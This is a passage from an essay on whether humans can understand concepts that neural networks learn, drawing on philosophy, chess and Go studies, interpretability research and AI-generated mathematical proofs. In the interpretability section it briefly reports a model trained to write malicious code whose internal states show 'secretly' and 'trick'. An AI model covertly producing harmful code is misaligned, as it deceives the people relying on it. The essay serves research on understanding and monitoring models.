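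McGinn's prediction depends on how the learner forms its concepts. He holds that greater intelligence wouldn't remove closure, so he has no reason to expect alien concepts from a network that only searches faster or remembers more. He would have a reason if the network formed concepts in a way people can't, even if it were less capable than a person. Actual networks don't clearly fit either description. They don't perceive or introspect as people do, but they learn from photographs, sentences and board positions that people can perceive. If McGinn's principle of homogeneity held for every learner, a network trained on brain recordings would be no closer than a neuroscientist to grasping the property that explains consciousness.

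*The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) argues that no mind could explain consciousness, whereas McGinn leaves open whether some other kind of mind could. According to the paper, any system that learns to represent the signals it receives can't explain those signals in terms of the objects it has constructed from them. If so, a more capable learner would be as baffled by its own experience as people are by theirs, and it would not have an explanatory concept that people lack. However, people do explain the signals from their eyes in terms of light and nerve cells, which they know about partly through those same signals. The argument is therefore incomplete without a further reason why such an explanation must leave experience out.

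### Explanation or skill

Deutsch says that artificial scientists will never use concepts that people are inherently unable to understand. For learners that aren't scientists in his sense, he says that a program can have great skill without creating explanations. Together, these views imply that people can understand any explanations a learner creates, but that if it has only a skill, there is no explanation to understand until somebody explains the skill.

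Riding a bicycle is an example of the second case. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, which brings the wheels back underneath. Many cyclists do this without knowing it, so they can't explain how they balance. But a physicist can work out an explanation by studying it, so balancing isn't incomprehensible.

Deutsch would probably put most existing networks in the second case. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy* (2024) quotes his 2012 remark that expecting to create an AGI without understanding how it works is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough.

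Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow much from Deutsch but disagree with this division. They call networks "proto-explainers" because a network that succeeds on new cases must have learned regularities in the world, and its internal workings contain the reasons for its answers. They think the explanation is already in the network and researchers can extract it. If they are right, a network might contain an explanation that depends on an alien concept, even without trying to explain anything.

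The second case also makes Deutsch's view harder to test. If people fail to learn a network's concept, he can say that the network only had a skill and that nobody has explained it yet. He may be right, but he could say the same about every failure, and he criticised Rees's idea for fitting every failure equally well.

*The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) offers some support for Deutsch's view. Fodor argued that a mind can't consider a hypothesis it has no concepts to express. The paper responds that a system with very few basic parts can express every possible computation, since some universal Turing machines need fewer than two dozen rules. It argues that human minds are also universal, because people learn to use universal programming languages. If so, people could express whatever a network computes. But being able to express a machine concept is only a first step towards understanding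 it, since the man in Searle's Chinese room can follow a program for speaking Chinese without understanding the language.

### Machine concepts, human concepts and the remainder

In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's picture of overlapping sets, alien concepts are the machine-only concepts that people could never learn. How many there are matters less than how much the machine's behaviour depends on them. A network might have thousands that hardly affect its behaviour, or a single one on which every decision depends. The strong form of explanatory optimism is therefore the view that people can understand everything important in a system's behaviour, and the weak form is the view that they can understand most of it.

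Both forms apply only to systems "within some explanatory complexity class". The phrase extends Deutsch's analogy with computational universality. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would like a theory on which some minds can understand any mind in the same class, but they leave the definition of such a class to later work.

This is a large gap, because whether the principle is true depends on how the class is defined. If the class contained only systems that people can understand, the principle would be true by definition. If it contained every universal computer, then on Deutsch's own account it would include the brains of apes, which don't understand what people understand. A useful definition would have to avoid both results and let us determine a machine's class before anyone has tried to understand it. Otherwise, when people failed to understand a machine, an optimist could always put it in a higher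 class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that either form of the principle is true, and they invite others to prove or refute them.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, divide a language model's concepts in nearly the same way. They call a distinction a *xeno-representation* if a model makes and uses it but no adequate human concept of it exists. A xeno-representation is an alien concept only if people could never acquire an adequate concept of it. People had no adequate concept of an electron in 1600, for example, but they later acquired one.

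They give an invented example of a feature inside a model that responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, and a late step in a computer program that changes its result. A person might say that each case overturns an expectation, but the model's category might be narrower than that phrase suggests. All their examples are hypothetical, so they show what an alien concept might be like but not that any exist.

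Pierucci and colleagues also use Cantor's theorem to argue that a network's internal states could be grouped in more ways than finite descriptions can express. This is true, just as there are more real numbers than finite names for them, but almost all of those groupings are arbitrary. As they acknowledge, the argument doesn't show that a network uses any of the groupings people can't describe.

### What reading a network requires

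Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to understand a network by studying its internal workings, including patterns of activity that stand for something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three conditions such a pattern must meet. If a chess network has a pattern that stands for a king in danger, the pattern should reliably indicate that the king is in danger, removing it should make the network play worse, and inserting it should make the network defend a king that is safe.

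Once researchers have found a pattern like this, somebody still has to work out that it stands for a king in danger. If most of the important patterns stood for alien concepts, nobody could work out what those patterns meant, and researchers would have a detailed description of the network that they couldn't understand. That is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the project depends on at least the weak form of optimism. But this dependence isn't evidence that the weak form is true.

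The weak form could also be true and still disappoint people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring "most" by how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. An explanation that correctly predicted 95 per cent of a chess network's moves would get about two wrong in a forty-move game, and the network might have won because of those two moves.

Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers can detect a pattern, measure when it is active, and change it to see how the model's behaviour changes, all without knowing what the pattern stands for. If a pattern always came before harmful behaviour, engineers could suppress it without understanding it. So if explanatory optimism failed completely, we could not understand the network, but some useful kinds of control over it could still be possible.

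Researchers have found many familiar concepts inside language models, such as sentiment, location and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap with human concepts because people wrote most of the training text, and companies then adjust the models to suit human preferences. But they also argue that the search is biased, because most methods look for concepts that researchers can already name and so are unlikely to find one that no human has. The findings show that the overlap is large, but researchers can't tell from them how many of the models' concepts lie outside it.

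Further training might also reduce the overlap. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which programs first learned to communicate in human language and were then trained to succeed at a task. The programs' messages drifted away from ordinary language, but the programs could still use them to communicate with each other. This is a reason to expect such systems to produce less readable messages, but not necessarily to have alien concepts, since people might still be able to translate the messages.

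### The case for incomprehensible machines

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) disagrees with the optimists and argues that a superintelligent machine will make some decisions that no human can completely understand, even with a fully accurate explanation.

One of Yampolskiy's examples is a network that decides on mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred facts with their weights would explain a decision accurately but wouldn't be very useful. Giving only the two most important facts would be clear but inaccurate, because the other 98 might have changed the decision. Yampolskiy concludes that the more accurate an explanation is, the harder it is to understand.

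This is often true if the concepts stay the same, but a new concept can make an explanation both shorter and more accurate, as the concept of an odd number did for the lamp with many switches. Yampolskiy also points out that some numbers can't be compressed without losing information, and he argues that some decisions must be like them. But a network that succeeds on new cases has found regularities, so its decisions are unlikely to be as patternless as a random number. People might still be unable to understand those regularities.

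He also argues from intelligence tests. Universities require higher scores for more demanding courses. For example, he reports that applicants in the mathematical sciences average 163 on the quantitative part of an American graduate admission test, while applicants in history average 148. He infers that understanding a subject takes a certain level of intelligence. Any concept that required an IQ above 250 would then be beyond everyone, since nobody has ever scored that high.

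This argument is weak. An IQ score compares a person with other people and doesn't measure an amount of understanding. The usual scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above average. If scores followed a bell curve that far out, about one person in 10<sup>23</sup> would reach it, which is more than ten trillion times the number of people alive. Nobody could calibrate a test for such a score, so we don't know what ability "an IQ of 250" would describe. Admission tests also help predict who will keep up with a course, not what someone could learn in fifty years with good teachers. And the argument assumes that some concepts require more intelligence than anyone has, which is what Yampolskiy needs to prove.

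Yampolskiy's argument from memory is better. People can hold about seven items in mind, he says, while a machine might hold a trillion. He compares people with simple kinds of computer that can't do what more powerful kinds can. A machine with a small fixed memory, for instance, can't check whether a very long row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets. But a person with paper can, and he concedes that people belong with the more powerful machines "theoretically, given infinite time". His claim is therefore about what people will manage in practice, where Deutsch already accepts that they have limits.

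*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) makes a related claim about what it calls the Intelligence Horizon. People can understand a machine's strategy only if they can break it into steps small enough for a human mind. Otherwise, they can see that it works but not why. This explains clearly how a theory could be too complex for people, but the paper's main example doesn't fit it well. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as decisive. The move surprised experts, but that doesn't show that nobody could ever break it into steps.

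### The predictions side by side

The first row of the table gives each author's stated view. The other rows are mostly inferences, although Yampolskiy does say that simplified explanations are less accurate.

| | Chomsky | McGinn | Deutsch | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated view | A differently structured mind might find human mysteries simple | More intelligence alone doesn't remove closure | Artificial scientists will use no concepts that people can't understand | People can't completely understand some decisions of a superintelligence |
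| What people gain from good teaching | Mastery of concepts within human range, but not of others | Mastery, unless people have no way to form the concept | Full understanding, once somebody finds the explanation | A simpler, less accurate version |
| Does more time help? | Only within human range | Not if the concept is closed to people | Yes, especially with tools | In theory, but not enough in practice |
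| How does learning fail? | Abruptly, at a boundary nobody has mapped | Abruptly, even for simple concepts | Gradually, as explanations get longer | Gradually, as decisions get more complex |
| Does training on human data matter? | It makes overlap likelier, but structure still matters | Only if it changes how the learner forms concepts | It may make concepts easier to learn, but isn't necessary | Not much, because complexity is the obstacle |

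McGinn and Yampolskiy are both pessimists about human understanding, but they expect people to fail with different concepts. Yampolskiy should expect people to have the most trouble with the longest and most complicated explanations. McGinn should also expect people to fail to understand some short explanations, even though they can master much longer ones.

### A test that could separate the views

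Researchers could choose a concept that a network uses, teach it to people, and test them on new cases. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes such a test for a superhuman chess concept. A language model gives the learner examples of the concept and writes quizzes to find gaps in their understanding. The learner then judges whether the concept applies to new chess positions.

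The learners should be allowed to use notes, diagrams and computers for as long as they like, but not the network that has the concept. Otherwise they could ask it for the answers.

The important result is whether learning levels off short of mastery. Suppose guessing gives a score of 50 per cent. One learner halves her errors every hundred hours, so she scores 75 per cent after a hundred hours and about 94 per cent after three hundred. Another learner can never score more than 75 per cent, but he halves his distance from that limit every 25 hours, so he scores about 73 per cent after a hundred hours. On a test of a hundred questions, a two-point difference could easily be chance, so nobody could yet tell which learner would keep improving. After three hundred hours, the difference would be obvious.

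Learners may also score well by using a familiar concept that resembles the new one, like the imaginary rat that chose odd-numbered doors instead of prime-numbered ones. A good test therefore needs many cases where the nearest familiar concepts give the wrong answer.

A perfect score would show only that people could use the concept, whereas Deutsch claims that they can understand explanations. Researchers should therefore also ask the learners to explain the concept to others. The experiment in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) could be a model for this. Participants pass strategies down through several generations, and some groups also learn from an AI. The researchers compare how well the last generations perform and check whether participants describe the AI's counterintuitive strategy in writing.

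If the learners failed, the cause might be the teaching. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that an overly complex explanation could leave people worse at a simple game than if they had taught themselves. The game had the same structure as noughts and crosses, so it can't have been beyond their ability. According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), an explanation can do harm if learners have to search through more possibilities than they can hold in mind. It also won't help if applying it is no easier than solving the problem without it.

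Researchers could try to rule out bad teaching by giving the same lessons to a second network that lacked the concept. If that network also failed to learn it, the lessons were probably at fault. If it succeeded, the lessons contained enough information, though perhaps not in a form that people could use. The evidence that the concept was closed to people would grow stronger as more teachers, notations and examples failed, especially if other networks easily learned the concept from a short explanation. It would never be conclusive, because somebody might still find a better way to teach the concept.

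Successfully teaching people one of these concepts would show only that they can grasp that one. McGinn could accept any number of successes and say that those concepts were never closed to people. Researchers would also probably teach the concepts they found easiest to identify, which may be the ones most like human concepts. A success would be a bigger problem for Yampolskiy, who says that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable, because a single clear exception would refute that claim.

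## Teaching people concepts found inside neural networks

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this test with chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they looked for new concepts inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, and then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters. They released an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023.

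Much of what AlphaZero learned is familiar. McGrath and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although AlphaZero had trained without human games. They chose those concepts in advance, so this method couldn't reveal new ones. But another method that didn't start from human labels found several patterns that people could interpret. This is weak evidence against the idea that a learner with a different structure will mostly use concepts of its own.

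### How the researchers found new concepts

AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers at each layer of its network. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights for one layer. Multiplying each of that layer's numbers by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

They used AlphaZero's own choices to find the weights. Before it moves, the program explores possible continuations and picks the one it rates best. If it clearly prefers one line of play to another, the better line presumably contains more of something useful, or less of something harmful. In the first case, the researchers looked for weights that solved this problem:

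minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|, with *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step

Here *v* is the list of weights, *z*⁺ is the network's list of numbers in the better line, and *z*⁻ is its list at the same step of the worse line. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, 5, 2 and 1 in the better line and 3, 2 and 4 in the worse one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 would give the better line a score of 5 and the worse line a score of 3. Minimising the total size of the weights sets most of them to zero, which keeps out irrelevant information. If AlphaZero was avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

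The researchers searched for concepts in positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it disagreed about the best move. They also looked for layers where AlphaZero's games contained information that human games lacked. In one late layer, the activity from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent ways, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those in the grandmasters' games, so the difference seems to come from the information the network extracted from them.

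Most of the concepts they found this way could have been familiar or useless, so they applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another network could learn. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned much more from the positions illustrating the concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

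The second filter was novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from the patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games and from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction however many patterns they used.

In Schut and colleagues' study, the first filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts because the student already knew them, not because it had failed to learn them. The second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, which left fewer than two in a hundred.

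Even so, the first filter makes the study a poor way to look for alien concepts. Before any grandmaster saw the concepts, the researchers discarded those that examples couldn't teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero, and people might well be unable to learn those too. But that earlier version had the same design as its teacher, unlike a human brain, so a concept could pass the filter and still be beyond people. The grandmasters could therefore have failed to learn the concepts they were shown.

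### What four grandmasters learned

All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Each studied three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept at each stage. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles went together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

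| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16 better than 7 out of 15, but the choice between them makes little difference to the total.

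Across the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the standard error looks too small. With eight positive whole-number changes, three zeros and two negative changes that add up to 11, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven, which is still some evidence of an improvement, but much weaker.

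Even a real improvement needn't mean the players learned the concepts. The later puzzles might have been easier, since the researchers divided the few puzzles at random. The players might also have realised that AlphaZero tended to choose surprising moves and started looking for those. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think such experienced players already look for surprising moves.

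A control group could have settled this. Other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then taken the same final test. The researchers ran a similar control for the student network by also training it on random positions, but they didn't run one for the grandmasters.

A puzzle for one of the concepts shows what the players may have learned. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn near the king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Because the pawn move weakened Black's king, White could later give up the queen (nine points by the usual count) for a knight and a bishop (six in total) and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if Black had not pushed the pawn.

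Anyone who knows chess can follow this explanation. It is harder to say what this puzzle has in common with the others that illustrate the same concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals while improving one's own position, but they admit that this may not capture all of it. The grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. So people could explain a particular plan, and perhaps use the concept in new positions, without being able to define it exactly.

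These results weakly support the view that people can learn some of the concepts found in a superhuman network. Deutsch would expect this, but Chomsky and McGinn can accept it too. Yampolskiy could point out that the players still missed more than half the final puzzles, as they might if they had grasped only a simplified version of the concepts. The players took only one test before the lessons and one after, so it is unclear whether their scores would have kept rising.

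A network's skill can also be narrower than it looks. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Its play drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Some of its concepts may therefore be habits that suit familiar positions rather than general truths about chess. This modestly supports Deutsch's distinction between skill and explanation.

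### Did Go players learn reasons or copy moves?

The evidence from Go covers far more players, although nobody chose particular concepts to teach them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move.

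The quality of professional Go play changed little for 66 years. It rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.09 points, which suggests that players were experimenting more and doing it much better.

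The players might have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for this. They found that the roughly 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice had also improved. Moves made just after an opponent departed from the program's preferred sequence had improved too, although a memorised sequence would no longer help at that point. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 per cent of games had reached a previously unseen sequence by move 21.

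Other evidence suggests that players did copy. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) studied 749,190 moves from around the time a superhuman program became publicly available. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, they report that players improved most in the early part of the game and that their moves matched the program's suggestions more often. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* hypothesises that people copy the programs' solutions and keep them in use. Players could have both memorised openings and learned more general lessons for later in the game.

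The tests by Shin and colleagues are good evidence against pure memorisation, but they don't show that players understood why their new moves worked. A player might learn that a certain kind of corner exchange usually turns out well and apply this rule in games that no program has played, just as someone can use the theorem about odd numbers on new sums without having seen a proof.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), a study of 1.3 million moves, reports that players learned once they could observe the programs' reasoning, not just their moves. The essayist Karlsson dates this change to about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, when the free program Leela Zero came out and tools such as Lizzie began to display its reasoning. But he notes that direct access also let players study enormous numbers of positions, so they could have learned from the reasoning or from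 seeing many more examples. And a display of possible continuations shows what would happen after each move, but not necessarily a general reason why one move is better.

Shin and colleagues' comparison over time has no control group either, but a natural experiment partly makes up for this. *Computers and chess masters* recounts that players in the Korean Army who had no access to an open program didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement, though military service may have affected the players in other ways.

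The same review reports that the improvement Choi and colleagues measured levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. People still play far worse than the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, a rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would beat it in about one game in 1,600.

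Yampolskiy would predict that a learner levels off short of mastery, and McGinn would predict the same for a concept closed to people. But Go professionals have limited time for each move and can't use notes or computers during a match, while the program can examine thousands of continuations. Their results therefore reflect what people can do at the board, not how much they could understand with years of study and every available tool. Go provides fairly strong evidence that people can learn useful lessons from a superhuman program, but very weak evidence about whether anything in it is closed to them.

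### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names for them, but people may need names in other subjects. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines have different concepts, so existing words will often describe the machine's concepts badly. They propose coining new words that are general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey precise information.

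If chess players called the concept with the provoked pawn "luring", the name could help them collect examples, argue about doubtful cases and notice when they had misunderstood the concept, though it wouldn't teach them the concept by itself. Tokens seem to have helped chimpanzees match relations in a similar way.

Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea with two new words for a language model. One controlled the length of its answers, and the other made the answers more varied. This shows that people can use a new word to tell a machine what they want. But people already have the concepts of length and variety, so the experiments didn't test whether a new word could help people acquire a concept that only a machine had. The results therefore don't favour any of the predictions about alien concepts.

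### What a language model can put into words

If a language model already has a word for one of its concepts, researchers may be able to use the word to find the concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a method for this developed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They calculated how much a small change in the activity at one layer would change the activity at the last layer, which determines the output. They averaged the results over a thousand sample texts to pick out what the model is generally ready to produce, not just what it produces in one context.

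They call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such rates of change. At any point in the model's processing, it lists the words the model is most ready to output. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word appeared in the request or the answer. When the model read a protein's raw sequence, the lens showed the protein's biological function. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

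Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space, their name for the part of the activity that consists of small combinations of these directions. The model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. So that reasoning depends on concepts that people have words for. This moderately supports the weak form of explanatory optimism, though the reasoning might also depend on something without a name.

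The lens couldn't easily reveal a concept that has no word, because it can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary. Such a concept would either not appear or appear as a few familiar words that roughly fitted. The basic method also has difficulty with some ordinary concepts, because their names take more than one token. Its results for the model's early layers are mostly unreadable.

Gurnee and colleagues say that most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. According to a blog post by the company Apolo, a second-hand source, the J-space accounts for just a few per cent of the variance in the model's activity. Variance measures how much the activity changes, not how much the changes matter, so this figure doesn't mean that people can understand only a few per cent of the model. In a recording of a house's electricity use, for example, the doorbell accounts for far less of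 the variation than the oven, even though only the doorbell shows that someone is at the door.

People can also name many things that a model might never mention. For example, language models track the current word's part of speech and the number of characters in a line of text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such processing to the way a reader's brain controls breathing and posture. Researchers may be able to explain these processes even if the model can't describe them.

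How much of a model's activity people can label is also a separate question from how well they can predict its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its steps match the steps inside the network. Suppose one program multiplies 19 by 17 by adding up seventeen 19s, and another uses the school method. They give the same answers, so each is a behaviourally faithful explanation of the other, but neither is explanatorily faithful because their steps differ. So researchers who could predict everything a model did might still not have found its concepts. And if they had labelled only a tenth of its activity, the rest might still be easy for them to learn to name.

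### "Not yet" and "never"

AlphaGo's surprising move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016 shows how quickly the limits of human knowledge can change. The program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a person would play it, and Schut and colleagues use it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. Professionals have since come to choose Go programs' moves much more often, and have learned to use some of the concepts that people lacked in 2016.

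People may have been moving towards the machines' style of play before the machines existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, in human games from the last 300 years, players' moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Players couldn't have copied the program for most of that time, so this modestly supports the view that people and machines are discovering many of the same things about Go. But agreement could keep rising for centuries without people reaching some of the program's concepts.

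The five chess concepts on which the grandmasters' scores didn't improve are perhaps the best candidates for concepts that people can't learn. Other networks could learn them from examples, so the examples must have contained some of the necessary information. But each player saw solutions to only about four puzzles per concept, while the student networks went through their training examples up to 50 times. The players also had a fixed amount of time and couldn't try their own moves to see how AlphaZero would reply, and Schut and colleagues suggest changing both. Until somebody does, the lack of improvement could mean that people can't learn these concepts, that the final puzzles were harder, or that four examples weren't enough.

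## Machine proofs that people can check but may not understand

AlphaZero's solutions showed the grandmasters which moves to play but not why. A complete proof gives reasons, because each step follows from earlier ones. If specialists had plenty of time to study such a proof and still couldn't see why the theorem was true, missing steps wouldn't be the cause. A computer can also confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands it. Mathematics is therefore better suited than chess or Go to distinguishing between knowing that something is true and seeing why.

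### What a computer check establishes

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language for theorems. A small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip the proof and read the statement and the definitions it uses. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) mentions a release of AI-written results, which Kallel and El Louadi examined, in which the statements people had to read were a small fraction of the whole proof.

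*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) points out that people still have to establish what a formal statement means. Suppose somebody wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but defines "prime" so loosely that every odd number counts. The kernel will accept a one-line proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number.

Even when the statement is right, someone who relies on Lean knows that the theorem is true without seeing why, like the pupil who believed the teacher about odd numbers.

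### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had to face the difference between checking a proof and understanding it in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours.

To start the proof, we suppose that some maps need five colours and take one with as few regions as possible. If one of its regions has only three neighbours, we can merge that region into a neighbour, and the smaller map can be coloured with four colours. When we put the region back, its neighbours use at most three colours, so a fourth is free for it and the map doesn't need five. The smallest counterexample therefore can't contain a region with three neighbours. It must contain one with five or fewer, but this simple argument fails at five. Alfred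 Kempe thought he had dealt with that case in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a mistake eleven years later.

Appel and Haken looked at groups of regions instead of single regions. They made a list of groups and showed that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that a smallest counterexample could not contain any of them. The list had nearly two thousand entries, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, an essay on mathematics and AI (Gamburd, 2026).

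The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether an argument was a proof if no mathematician had surveyed all of it. Haken told a congress in 1978 that the computer could have printed the whole proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, but asked who would want to see it.

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the Fields Medallist William Thurston wrote that the complaints came from people wanting to understand why the theorem was true as well as know that it was, and had little to do with doubt. He held that mathematicians make progress by helping people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way of doing so.

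Later work made the proof easier to trust but not much easier to understand. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas cut the list to 633 groups. In 2005 Georges Gonthier had a computer check an entire proof in Coq, a language similar to Lean, but the computer still had to go through hundreds of cases.

People understand more of the four color theorem's proof than of the Pythagorean triples proof. They know why checking a finite list of cases settles the question for infinitely many maps, and they can follow any single case. But they know of no general reason why every case works out, and there may not be one.

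### What machines proved in 2026

In 1976 people had the ideas and the computer did the tedious part. By 2026 machines were finding the arguments as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI. A program marks the final answers, so the score doesn't show whether people could learn anything from the model's reasoning.

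Whole proofs are more informative. In August, OpenAI published ten results whose arguments a model had produced. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

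About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, and the rest are less certain. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If a specialist can't follow a paper without a Lean proof, the reason may be a mistake in the paper rather than a limit of human understanding.

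People can understand a mathematical result long before anyone has digested its proof. Mathematicians use the zeta function to study how the primes are spread out, and the Riemann hypothesis says that this function is never zero to the right of a certain line. Until October, they could rule out zeros only in a region that got thinner the higher they looked. One of OpenAI's papers claims that a whole strip has no zeros, as thezvi (2026) explains in *New Math from OpenAI*. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had done this would receive "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The paper is readable partly because people edited it.

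### A proof that took half an hour to explain

The best accounts of reading such proofs concern the equations of fluid flow. The Navier-Stokes equations describe fluids with friction, and the simpler Euler equations leave out friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which is called a blowup. For Navier-Stokes, the question carries a prize of $1 million.

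Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out a strategy by hand. They stacked infinitely many smooth solutions that together produced a blowup. But the outside force driving the fluid was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that two groups using AI relied heavily on this work and appear to have overcome the obstacle.

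One group, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, solved the Euler version with the help of several language models. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". They had a Lean-checked proof by 22 August. Gamburd recounts that before the end of September, Buckmaster had explained its main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour telephone call.

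Less than six weeks after the computer check, one person understood the main ideas well enough to explain them in conversation, though Buckmaster apologised for the written version and described one of the papers as "AI slop". This is good evidence that people can grasp the ideas in a very badly written text. But Buckmaster had spent a year on the problem, Tao is one of the world's leading mathematicians, and humans devised the underlying strategy. The call also covered only the main ideas.

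### A proof that resisted

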